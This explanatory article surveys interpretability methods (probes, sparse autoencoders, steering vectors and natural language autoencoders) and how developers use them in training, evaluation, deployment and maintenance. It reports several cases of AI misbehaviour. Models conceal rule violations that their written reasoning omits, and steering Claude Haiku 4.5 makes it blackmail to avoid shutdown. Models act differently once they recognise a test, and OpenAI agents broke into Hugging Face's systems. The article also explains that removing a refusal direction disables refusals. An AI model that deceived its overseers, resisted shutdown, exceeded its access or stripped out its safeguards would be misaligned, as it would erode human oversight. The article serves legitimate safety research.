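# Interpretability and introspection tools in the training, evaluation, deployment and maintenance of AI systems

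## The model lifecycle and what it means to look inside a model

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a neural network computes internally and how those computations produce its behaviour. A neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots and many modern robots, has a very large number of numerical settings, called weights, that a training procedure adjusts automatically. Engineers choose the procedure and the data, but they do not write the computation that results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes the result as a gap between what models can do and what anyone understands about how they do it.

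Developers mostly judge a network from outside, by giving it inputs and scoring its outputs. This is fast, takes little computing and scales well, but it has limits. Two models can give identical answers on a test while relying on different computations, and one may fail as soon as the questions change. A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test. And tests can show that a model has a capability but can't prove that it lacks one. Interpretability tools address these limits by reading, and sometimes changing, the numbers that a network computes on the way to its answer. They take more computing and more of researchers' time, and Barez and colleagues recommend using them alongside output tests.

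### The four stages

An AI model goes through training, evaluation before release, deployment and maintenance, and its developer makes different decisions at each stage. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez et al., 2026) proposes judging interpretability by its effect on such decisions. It counts a finding as actionable if it leads someone to do something they would not otherwise have done.

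The developer first trains a language model to predict text from a very large corpus, then trains it further with examples and rewards so that it follows instructions. During training, the developer decides which data to include, which behaviour to reward, and whether an intermediate version of the model (a checkpoint) is sound enough to build on.

In evaluation before release, the developer decides whether to release the model, to whom, and with which safeguards. For example, Anthropic released one model under two names in November 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). Claude Fable 5.2 is broadly available and has strict safeguards on cybersecurity and biology, while organisations must apply for Claude Mythos 5.2. Evaluation time is often short. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models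 For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025.

In deployment, the decision is whether to answer each request, block it, or pass it to a slower, more careful check. When Fable 5.2's safeguards block a cybersecurity or biology request, for example, Anthropic serves a reply from an older model.

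Maintenance begins once the model is in use. Users find faults, attackers find new ways to exploit it, and the developer must choose between retraining the model, making a narrower repair and withdrawing it, and decide whether old test results still apply. Barez and colleagues point out that when a model changes after release, its evaluation describes an earlier version, not the one in use. Orgad and colleagues see targeted repairs as one of the most promising uses of interpretability, since retraining is expensive and can introduce new faults, though they add that such repairs are not yet fully practical.

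### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Most current language models are transformers, a network design that dates from 2017. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a stack of layers, often several dozen. Each layer has two main components. Attention moves information between tokens, so that the numbers for "bank" can take in information from the word "river" earlier in the sentence. A multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the numbers for each token separately. Both components add their results to the numbers already there. Leaving aside a rescaling step:

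vector after layer 5 = vector after layer 4 + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. Each token has its own, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. A prompt of 1,000 tokens in a model with 60 layers therefore produces 60,000 residual-stream activations, each thousands of numbers long, before the first word of the reply appears. After the last layer, the model turns the latest token's vector into a probability for every possible next token, chooses one, appends it to the text and repeats.

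Each layer only adds to the vector, so the vector at any depth equals the starting vector plus everything earlier components added. Researchers can therefore separate it into these parts and examine how much each component contributed.

### Concepts as directions

A single position in that list rarely has a clear meaning, and nothing in the residual stream makes any one position special. Many researchers instead look for meaning in directions, which are particular combinations of all the numbers. According to the linear representation hypothesis, a concept can correspond to a direction, and the dot product of an activation with that direction roughly measures how strongly the concept is present.

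The blog Astral Codex Ten illustrates the idea with an imaginary network that has only three numbers. Suppose its activations average (0.8, 0, 0.35) across many texts about cats, and treat that as the cat direction. A new token now produces the activation (0.7, 0.2, 0.4). The dot product multiplies the matching entries and adds the results:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0 × 0.2 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 0.56 + 0 + 0.14 = 0.70

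Another token produces (0.1, 0.9, 0), which gives 0.08 + 0 + 0 = 0.08. The 0.9 adds nothing because the cat direction has a weight of zero in that position. With a threshold of 0.4, a detector would flag only the first token as cat-related. In practice, researchers usually subtract the average over texts without cats, to isolate what is particular to cats, or learn the direction through training.

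Real activations have thousands of numbers, so a vast number of directions can lie almost at right angles to one another. According to the superposition hypothesis, models use these directions to store more concepts than the activations have numbers. Neither hypothesis is settled. Barez and colleagues cite many concepts that simple directions detect well, and others that models represent as curved or otherwise non-linear structures. They regard the linear picture as a useful approximation. Where it holds, developers can also use a direction to change a model's behaviour, by adding it to or removing it from the activations while the model runs. A direction used this way is called a steering vector.

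### Probes, sparse autoencoders and features

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to detect one property, such as a harmful request. They run labelled examples through the model, save the activations at a chosen layer, and fit the direction that best separates examples with the property from those without it. A basic linear probe takes the dot product of this direction with each token's activation and averages the scores over the prompt. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) compared how well this design and more elaborate ones detect requests to Google's Gemini models for help with cyberattacks. Probes need very little extra computation, because the model has already computed the activations while reading the prompt. A high score shows that the information is present in the activation, but only an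 intervention can show whether the model uses it.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that rewrites an activation as a weighted sum of directions from a large learned dictionary, with nearly all the weights at zero. Training minimises the squared difference between the original and rebuilt activations, plus a penalty on the total size of the weights, which pushes most of them to zero. A popular variant drops the penalty and keeps only the largest weights, commonly between 32 and 150. The dictionary has more directions than the activation has numbers, typically four to eight times as many in the middle layers, so an activation of 4,000 numbers would have a dictionary of 16,000 to 32,000 directions.

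A feature is a dictionary item or direction that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The SAE does not name its items, so researchers or a second language model read the passages on which an item is most active and propose a label. *White-Box Interpretability* (2026), a third-party summary of Anthropic's published assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, lists "strategic manipulation" and "security bypass" among the labels for that model. Such labels are hypotheses. Barez and colleagues require that a feature's strength predict the concept and that changing the feature change the related behaviour. Many candidates match their concepts less well on closer inspection. For example, Astral Codex Ten describes a feature labelled "God" that could also respond to any vaguely awe-inspiring text.

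### Black-box and white-box methods

A black-box method uses only what goes into a model and what comes out, so anyone who can send prompts can apply it. A white-box method reads or changes activations or weights, so its user needs either the weights or an interface through which the developer exposes some of the internals without handing over the model. The terms describe methods here, though an older usage applies them to models. *Transparent AI* (Ramachandram, Joshi and colleagues, 2025) calls a neural network a black box and a decision tree, whose rules a person can follow, a glass box.

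Writers on AI audits often add a grey-box category, but they disagree about what it covers. Charnock and colleagues use the term for limited access to internals, such as the probabilities of output words or some of the activations. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses it for the logs, system prompts and records of tool use that a company holds when it deploys somebody else's model. By the definitions above, a tool that reads even one layer's activations is white-box, and a search through logs of prompts and replies is black-box.

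Access to a model depends largely on a person's role. The developer has full access, while a regulator who arrives after an incident typically has only inputs and outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) observes that outside auditors are often limited to the same, unless the developer chooses to give them more. In 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) reports that the researchers could not query the main model involved.

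More access helps some audits more than others. Goyal and colleagues trained small networks as simulated auditors and varied how deep into the audited model the auditor could see, how many queries it had, and how large it was. Extra queries and a larger auditor mattered more than access for estimating whether a classifier treated two groups differently, but access was decisive for detecting whether a developer had swapped in a false response. In lie detection on four language models, most of the benefit came from the first hidden layer added to the auditor's access, and deeper access did not always help with kinds of lie absent from the auditor's training. These results are lower bounds, since a better-designed auditor might do more with the same access.

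Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning consists of output tokens, so Charnock and colleagues include it under black-box access, although it looks like a view inside the model. It can also leave things out. *Section 4a* (2026), a summary of another part of the Mythos Preview assessment, reports that Anthropic regularly found internal representations of rule violation and concealment active during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of either.

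### Two meanings of introspection

Some developers use "introspection" to mean their own inspection of a model, much as programmers use it to mean examining a program while it runs. An engineer who reads a probe score is introspecting the system in this sense, and the model contributes only its activations.

Introspection also refers to a model reporting on itself. A self-report is a model's own statement about its internal state, and an introspection method elicits such a statement, either from the model or from a copy that researchers have trained for the purpose. Asking a chatbot why it gave an answer is a black-box method, since the explanation is only more output, while feeding one of the model's activations to a trained copy and asking for a description is a white-box method.

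Both kinds of report rest on the idea that a model is better placed than an outsider to describe its own computation. Barez and colleagues find evidence for and against this. Models can sometimes identify a concept that researchers have inserted into their activations, without any training for the task. In another experiment, however, models predicted their own sampling temperature (the setting that controls how random their word choices are) no better than they predicted other models'.

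### From probing classifiers to release decisions

Researchers were examining the hidden representations of small networks in the 1980s, but probing became a standard technique only between about 2015 and 2019, when a series of studies used it to recover properties such as sentence length and syntactic category from activations. By mid-2024, researchers had applied SAEs to models with billions of parameters and extracted millions of features, which raised hopes of a complete map of a model's concepts. Those hopes soon faded, as different teams mapping the same model got different results and lie detectors that relied on the maps generally failed to beat simpler methods, according to Astral Codex Ten. In December 2025, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) explained why Nanda's team at Google DeepMind had turned from reverse-engineering whole models to work that it could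 test against concrete safety goals. Anthropic had already put interpretability to practical use before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. It suppressed features that were active when the model recognised a test, and in some cases misaligned behaviour increased, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. In January 2026, Kramár and colleagues reported that probes were screening for misuse in public versions of Gemini, and by November Anthropic was using interpretability research, along with transcript reviews and outside testing, in its risk assessment of Mythos 5.2. The basic science remains in dispute. In an October 2026 post quoted at length in thezvi's *I Can See Everything*, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated that about 90% of neurons in one open model have a single main job, counting positive and negative activations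 separately, and argued that the field had misread the classic evidence for superposition.

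## Steering a model by changing its activations

Steering vectors change a model's activations, and later layers compute the reply from the altered values. A developer can therefore change the model's behaviour without retraining it or adding to the prompt. Most current work builds on contrastive activation addition, a method from 2023 and 2024 that derives the vector from pairs of examples.

### Building the vector and adding it

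The developer first collects texts that differ in the concept of interest. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) did this for seven behaviours in four open models with 7 to 8 billion weights. For sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear, it used 900 prompts, each with a sycophantic answer and an opposing one. The model reads both versions, and the developer saves the activation at the token that carries the answer. The steering vector v is the average activation for the sycophantic answers minus the average for the opposing ones. Because both sets of answers share the same prompts, the subtraction largely removes the effect of topic.

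While the model writes a reply, the developer adds a scaled copy of v to the activation h of each token:

h′ = h + α‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The double bars stand for a vector's length, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Dividing v by its length keeps only its direction, and α sets the size of the push as a fraction of the activation's length. An α of 0.1 moves the activation by a tenth of its length, and a negative α pushes it away from the concept. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) used this form with values of α from 0.02 to 0.8.

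Suppose a toy network has activations of only three numbers. Two sycophantic answers produce (4, 2, 5) and (4, 0, 5), with a mean of (4, 1, 5). Two frank answers produce (0, 1, 2) and (2, 1, 0), with a mean of (1, 1, 1). Then v = (3, 0, 4), which has length √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5, and v/‖v‖ = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The middle number drops out because it is the same on average in both groups. A new token now has the activation h = (2, 1, 2), of length 3. With α = 0.5:

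h′ = (2, 1, 2) + 0.5 × 3 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (2, 1, 2) + (0.9, 0, 1.2) = (2.9, 1, 3.2)

The change raises the dot product with the sycophancy direction from 2 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 2.8 to 4.3.

The removal variant takes out whatever part of h lies along the direction, its projection:

h′ = h − (h · v/‖v‖) v/‖v‖ = (2, 1, 2) − 2.8 × (0.6, 0, 0.8) = (0.32, 1, −0.24)

The dot product with the direction is now 0.32 × 0.6 − 0.24 × 0.8 = 0, so later layers can no longer get information about sycophancy from that direction. Removing a direction doesn't require choosing a strength. The method became well known in 2024, when Arditi and colleagues showed that the direction separating harmful from harmless prompts also controls refusal. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) recounts that models stop refusing when this direction is removed.

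### Other sources of directions

A developer who already has a sparse autoencoder (SAE) can skip the paired examples, because each feature in its dictionary is a direction. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) use a version of this called clamping in *Steering LLMs?*. The developer saves the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, sets one feature to a chosen value, rebuilds the activation and adds the saved part back. Without that last step, the SAE's reconstruction errors would also change the model's behaviour.

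Changing the activation of a single neuron can also steer a model. Each neuron in an MLP layer adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by the neuron's activation, so raising or lowering the activation shifts the residual stream along that vector.

Developers can also make a steering vector by editing a text description of an activation. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, introduced a pair of models for producing such descriptions. The first turns an activation into text, and the second turns the text back into an activation. A developer can change one phrase in a description, run both versions through the second model and take the difference between the results as a steering vector for the edit. The vector's quality depends on how accurately the second model reconstructs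 activations, which is what the pair is trained to improve, according to Anthropic's *Natural language autoencoders*.

### Choosing the layer

Steering tends to work in a band of layers around the middle of a model, but the band varies between models. Raj first pushed in each direction at every layer to find the layer where the two effects differed most, then tested the nine layers around it at nine strengths and kept the one with the largest combined effect. The best layers were 35% to 52% of the way through the network in two Llama models and one from Mistral, and 63% to 70% in Qwen2.5. Within Llama 2, the best layer also varied by behaviour, but only from layer 11 to 13 of 32.

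In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) steered dozens of behaviours, so they used one layer per model near the centre of the effective band (layer 16 of 34, 22 of 48 and 13 of 28). This saves a lot of testing, but the chosen layer will not be the best one for some behaviours.

### Choosing the strength

Steering strengths in different studies are not directly comparable because researchers use different units. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a coefficient of +1 moves the average activation without the behaviour onto the average activation with it, and the tests use coefficients from −2 to +2. In the toy example, a coefficient of +1 in these units would add all of v, a push of length 5, whereas the α of 0.5 above adds a push of length 1.5.

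Whatever unit is used to measure steering strength, steering too weakly has no noticeable effect and steering too strongly degrades the text. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) reports tests of coefficients from 1 to 20, with every answer graded automatically. The steered trait grew stronger as the coefficient increased, peaked at low to moderate values and then faded. Coherence and relevance fell steeply throughout and approached zero at the top of the range. Stronger steering worked better for a minority of targets, mostly format and style.

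The useful range of steering strengths can also begin abruptly. *Tool Calling is Linearly Readable and Steerable in Language Models* (2026) describes experiments that steered models' use of software tools. The eight instruction-trained models with at least 4 billion parameters reached high accuracy between strengths of 0.5 and 1.0, and higher strengths did no harm. Most smaller models needed stronger steering, and the smallest, with 270 million parameters, did not respond.

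*Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) describes the current practice for choosing steering strength as ad hoc tuning. The more careful studies first set a limit on damage, then look for the largest effect within it. Ong and colleagues find the widest range of strengths at which replies do not degenerate, and test five evenly spaced values inside it. Sadeghi and Becker measure how much steering shifts the model's next-token predictions on 200 neutral sentences, and compare directions only at strengths that cause the same shift. Otherwise a direction could look better merely because it shifted the predictions more.

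To limit lost ability, Raj accepted a steering strength only if the model's accuracy on three multiple-choice benchmarks, covering academic knowledge, science and common sense, stayed within 1, 3 or 5 percentage points of the original, allowing for sampling error. Raj then tested each chosen strength, unchanged, on new questions. The 56 cases combined seven behaviours, two directions and four models.

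With a budget of 1 point, 32 of the 56 cases had no usable strength. Of the other 24, only 9 (37.5%) still changed the behaviour and stayed within budget on the new questions. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 did (72.7%), and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did (76.8%). The effect on behaviour was much steadier, with steering moving the probability of the intended answer by an average of 12.5 points on the questions used for selection and 12.4 on new ones. Preserving the model's other abilities was therefore harder, although Raj notes that statistical uncertainty in the benchmarks may explain some of the failures at 1 point.

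### How steering compares with prompting and fine-tuning

Raj's tests measure whether steering works at all, but a developer also needs to know whether it works better than telling the model what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, January 2025) is the best-known comparison. The researchers took 500 concepts from the labels of SAE features for two Google models, the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, and generated 144 training examples per concept, half of them expressing it. They then tested how well each method worked the concept into answers to ten instructions. For steering, they tried 14 strengths per concept, chose the best on five of the instructions and scored it on the other five.

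A second language model gave each answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, addressing the instruction, and being fluent. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three grades, which is zero if any grade is zero. An answer that mentions the Golden Gate Bridge in every line but ignores the instruction therefore scores zero.

Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in text. They measured this by AUROC, the chance that a method gives a random text with the concept a higher score than a random text without it, so 0.5 is guessing. These are the averages over two layers of each model:

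| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning of activations (LoReFT) | not tested | 0.741 |
| Light fine-tuning of weights (LoRA) | not tested | 0.615 |
| Steering vector learned by training (ReFT-r1) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting outperformed every steering method, and its lead was larger on the larger model. Difference in means, the standard steering method, scored about a quarter as high as prompting. The best steering method, ReFT-r1, trains its vector to make the desired replies more likely instead of averaging examples.

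The result for SAEs depends partly on the labels. Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to concepts using the tags that people attach to posts on Stack Exchange, a family of question-and-answer sites, and chose a separate strength for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering then scored about as well as LoRA and far better than it had in AxBench. Prompting still scored higher, and its scores also rose with the simpler labels. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

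*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a successor to AxBench, found that steering worked less well as the target became more specific. It tested targets at three levels of detail. For example, the broadest might be to write redundantly, the next to restate each point in other words, and the narrowest to include the characters "(i.e.,". On Gemma 2 9B, with scores from 0 to 4, prompting averaged 3.10 over all levels and difference in means averaged 1.98. Difference in means scored 2.76 at the broadest level, close to prompting, but 0.07 at the narrowest, while prompting stayed around 3. The score of a vector trained on preferred and rejected answers fell less, from 2.94 to 1.72.

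Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, offer an explanation for part of the gap. They recorded how a prompt affects a model's activations and found that it changes some tokens strongly and barely changes others, whereas ordinary steering applies the same strength to every token. They trained a small module to imitate the effect of a successful prompt by computing a separate strength for each token. Applied at every layer, the module scored higher than prompting on the two AxBench subsets they used, with 0.871 against 0.731 on the smaller Gemma model and 1.120 against 1.075 on the larger. On the smaller model, the answers became noticeably less relevant to the question.

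On formatting instructions, the new steering method did not consistently beat a prompt, but the two worked well together. Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, followed 72.5% of the instructions with a prompt alone and 89.8% with a prompt and steering at one layer, while its coherence score fell from 84.6 to 82.2.

### Why a direction that predicts a behaviour need not control it

In the AxBench table, a linear probe was among the best detectors but nearly the worst steering method. Part of the reason is geometric. Suppose an activation has two numbers that both rise with text length, and the concept adds 1 to only the first. Three texts without the concept give (0, 0), (3, 3) and (6, 6), and three texts with it give (1, 0), (4, 3) and (7, 6). The first number alone is a poor detector, since a text without the concept can score 3 and a text with it only 1. The first number minus the second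 is always 0 without the concept and 1 with it, so the best probe is the direction (1, −1).

The concept, however, moves activations along (1, 0), which is also the difference in means. Steering along the probe's direction would lower the second number as well. The probe uses that number to cancel noise, but the concept doesn't affect it, so there is no reason to change it when steering.

Sadeghi and Becker tested this in three models with a series of directions running from the difference in means towards the best statistical separator. For truthfulness, the best detector had only 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means when their side effects were equal. For sentiment, the best detector steered about as well as the difference in means. But in 59 of the 60 combinations of ten layers, three models and two concepts, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference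 in means than the best direction for detection was.

The angle between the direction that best detects a behaviour and the one that best controls it varies by behaviour. In *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, the two directions are almost identical for output format but about 83° apart for hallucination, so a direction that detects hallucinations may not help correct them.

### Which features steer

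SAE features have a similar problem, since their labels describe when a feature is active, not what it causes. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a collection of preliminary results, gives a simple example. When a model was asked for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to be about green became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to red, but suppressing the other had no effect.

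The researchers then looked at which later features each of the two features feeds into, ranking the connections by their strength and by how often the connected features are active together. The feature that had changed the answer fed into features for naming colours, including one for saying the word "green". The other fed into features for hex codes, the numbers that specify colours in software. When the researchers asked the model for the hex code of green, suppressing the second feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

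To test whether these connections help in general, the researchers collected ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which steered the model on a given prompt. They asked Claude Opus 4.7 to rank the features in each group and scored where the correct one landed, with 0 meaning always first and 0.5 meaning chance. The score was 0.457 when Claude saw only the passages that most activate each feature. Adding the output words that each feature promotes lowered it to 0.446, adding the later connections instead lowered it to 0.381, and using all three gave 0.355. The improvement is modest, and ten groups is a small sample.

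The same method identified one of several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5. The model normally refuses to use blackmail to avoid being shut down in a test scenario, and recognises the scenario as a test. Strengthening that feature made the model blackmail, while strengthening the others had no effect. An auditor who chose a feature by its label could easily have tried one of the others and concluded that desperation doesn't contribute to the blackmail.

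### Side effects

A steering vector that controls its target behaviour usually changes other behaviours too. Ong and colleagues built vectors for 67 behaviours, such as thoroughness and refusal, in three open models, and had another model grade every reply from 1 to 4 on all 67. In the three models, 52, 52 and 47 of the vectors reliably changed their target behaviour. The researchers found significant side effects in 33% to 50% of the pairs of steered and unsteered behaviours they tested, or about 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. These side effects were typically 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

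A trade-off between elaborate and terse replies accounts for about 64% of the variation. For instance, pushing a model to show more initiative also tends to make its explanations longer. Other effects are harder to predict. Steering the smallest model towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

One common safety check measures the angle between a new steering vector and the refusal direction, on the assumption that a vector pointing elsewhere will not affect refusal. Ong and colleagues found no positive relation between the two vectors' similarity and the measured effect on refusal. Across all behaviours, the best measure of similarity explained at most 23% of the side effects. They predicted side effects better by learning from unsteered replies how a change at the steering layer affects a later layer,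 then applying a probe for each behaviour at that later layer. This method correctly predicted whether the largest side effects would be increases or decreases in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common outcome. It does not predict their exact size, so developers can use it only to decide what to test first.

Steering can also damage abilities that are not explicitly protected. With Raj's 3-point budget, accuracy fell by an average of 10.24 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems which the budget did not cover. However, the test had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 cases. Performance on multiple-choice questions also did not always carry over to free text. Steering for and against sycophancy moved written replies in the intended directions, but steering against hallucination raised the hallucination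 score from 1.86 to about 2.08 on a scale of 0 to 4, the same score as steering towards it.

### When to steer and when to prompt

For most purposes, a prompt is a better tool than steering. It needs no access to the model's internals, no paired examples and no search over layers and strengths, and it can convey narrow or multi-part instructions that a single direction can't. Steering also can't supply knowledge that a model lacks. Sadeghi and Becker steered three models towards answering "unknown" to trivia questions. This raised the rate of declined answers by 18 to 44 percentage points where a model's wrong answer varied between attempts, but by only 2 to 5 points where it kept repeating the same wrong answer. Steering rarely turned an error into a correct answer.

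Steering is preferable to prompting when the wording of a prompt would itself interfere. Heyman and Vandeputte also note that a user's message can override a prompt. An evaluator can't make a model behave as though nobody were testing it by telling it so, but can suppress the features that are active when it recognises a test. Developers can also vary the strength of steering to measure how a behaviour changes as a trait grows stronger. Some developers apply steering vectors during training to keep a model from acquiring an unwanted trait, and others steer robots whose instructions leave little room for nuance.

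Steering is also the standard way to test whether a model uses a signal that a probe or an SAE has found, and prompting can't test this. The test needs a comparison with random directions of the same strength, because a large enough push in any direction will change a model's output. Raj ran this control on all 109 distinct selected steering settings. The random directions had almost no effect on average, while the real vectors moved the intended answer's probability by about 12 points.

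## Getting a model's internal state described in words

A probe detects only the property its developer trained it on, and a sparse autoencoder can describe an activation only in terms of the features in its dictionary. Neither helps much when a developer does not yet know what to look for. Researchers have therefore tried to get descriptions of internal states in ordinary language, by training models to translate activations into text or answer questions about them, or by asking the model about itself. The resulting text is almost always fluent, so the hard part is determining how much of it is true.

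### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is the pair of models described in the previous section. The verbaliser describes an activation in text, and the reconstructor rebuilds the activation from that text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues published the method in May 2026. Both models start as copies of the model under study, but the reconstructor keeps only the layers up to the one that supplies the activations. The activation replaces the numbers that normally represent a placeholder token in the verbaliser's prompt. The verbaliser then writes four or five short snippets, up to about 500 tokens in total.

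Training minimises the squared distance between the original activation h and its reconstruction. If z is the description of h, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output:

loss = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers scale all activations to length 1 and report the result as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ (average of ‖h − mean activation‖²)

A reconstructor that always returned the mean activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. For example, if returning the mean gives an average error of 0.5 and the NLA's error is 0.15, the NLA scores 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7.

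This loss does not require the description to be readable, or even to be about the activation in any ordinary sense. In some early runs the text became garbled while the reconstruction kept improving. The researchers now warm-start both models. They cut passages of text at random points, record the activation at the last token, and ask Claude Opus 4.5 to list the features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. They then train the verbaliser to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After the warm start, the reconstructions typically explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance in the activations.

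Reinforcement learning (training by reward) then raises the figure to between 0.6 and 0.8. The verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and training makes the ones with the smallest reconstruction error more likely. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm-started verbaliser helps keep the text readable. For Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors.

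The two models could still have developed a private code that looks like English. To check, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points and translated them into French. These changes made the reconstructions only slightly worse, so most of the information is in the ordinary meaning of the words.

They also tested whether the descriptions match something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, the NLA description mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the rabbit-related words to mouse-related ones and steered the model at that one token with the resulting vector. With strong enough steering, the model stopped ending the couplet with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. The steering worked only about half the time,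 and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Because the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely. A second experiment avoids this problem. Opus 4.6 was told in its system prompt (a developer's instructions placed before the conversation) that even numbers would earn a reward, while the user asked for an odd number. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and steered with the new vector, the model gave odd numbers much more often; a random vector had less effect. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

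### How often the descriptions are wrong

NLAs confabulate. To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, check each claim the descriptions made about the text. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed roughly flat throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than claims about details. The description of a passage on Korean historical records got the subject right but cited a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

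The researchers therefore read the descriptions for themes and repetition, and confirm anything important by another method. In one case the descriptions led them to faulty training data. Researchers can check a claim about the text against the text itself, but they have nothing equivalent to compare with a claim about what the model was thinking.

Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, tested the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models. The text preceding the activation contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the NLAs' descriptions. Yet the descriptions also contained a lot of correct information. A judge model that saw only the descriptions answered 79% to 86% of classification questions about the text correctly, and picked the true continuation from ten candidates 97% to 99%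 of the time. The share of unsupported claims may overstate the errors, because a correct account of what the model expected next could also lack support in the preceding text.

Lek and colleagues then trained NLAs for three open models using the same recipe. Unsupported claims and writing faults became more common as reconstruction improved, whereas Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed flat. The two groups used different models and judged claims differently, so it is unclear which trend is typical.

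A reward for accurate reconstruction doesn't eliminate false claims, and *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports an experiment that helps to explain why. The researchers changed one claim in each description to make it false, and measured how much further the reconstruction moved from the true activation, as an angle. The false claim added 0.06 degrees, while substituting the description of a different activation added 23.86 degrees. The altered descriptions also identified their activation among 40 candidates as often as the originals did, about 95% of the time. The reward therefore depends heavily on describing the right activation and hardly at all on getting each claim right. Šekrst and Geld argue more generally in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a text can contain enough information to pick out an activation and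 still describe it incorrectly.

One remedy is to reward truth directly. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained NLAs for Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 500 steps, then for 50 more with an added reward for claims a judge model could verify and a penalty for claims it could show to be false. The descriptions became substantially more accurate, and the only clear drawback was that they mentioned artificially injected concepts less often. When the researchers used this reward from the start, the descriptions became vague and heavily hedged.

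Lek and colleagues changed the reconstruction task instead. In their version, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and has to remove the noise. Training can then reward a description for ruling out some of the activations the noisy copy might have come from, even if it doesn't improve the best single guess. Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in useful information and limited the growth in unsupported claims.

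Longer training can also make descriptions less useful. Results on all of Bazzani and Mossing's tests improved during the first 100 steps. After that, the descriptions became worse at revealing how a model was solving a maths problem and when a book was written, even though reconstruction kept improving. This is probably because training favours whatever helps to rebuild the activation, which isn't always what an auditor wants to know.

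NLAs generate about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations over a window of tokens and describing the average. This made it easier to spot invented facts, which left traces across a whole passage, but harder to recover a secret word that showed up at only a few tokens.

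### Activation oracles

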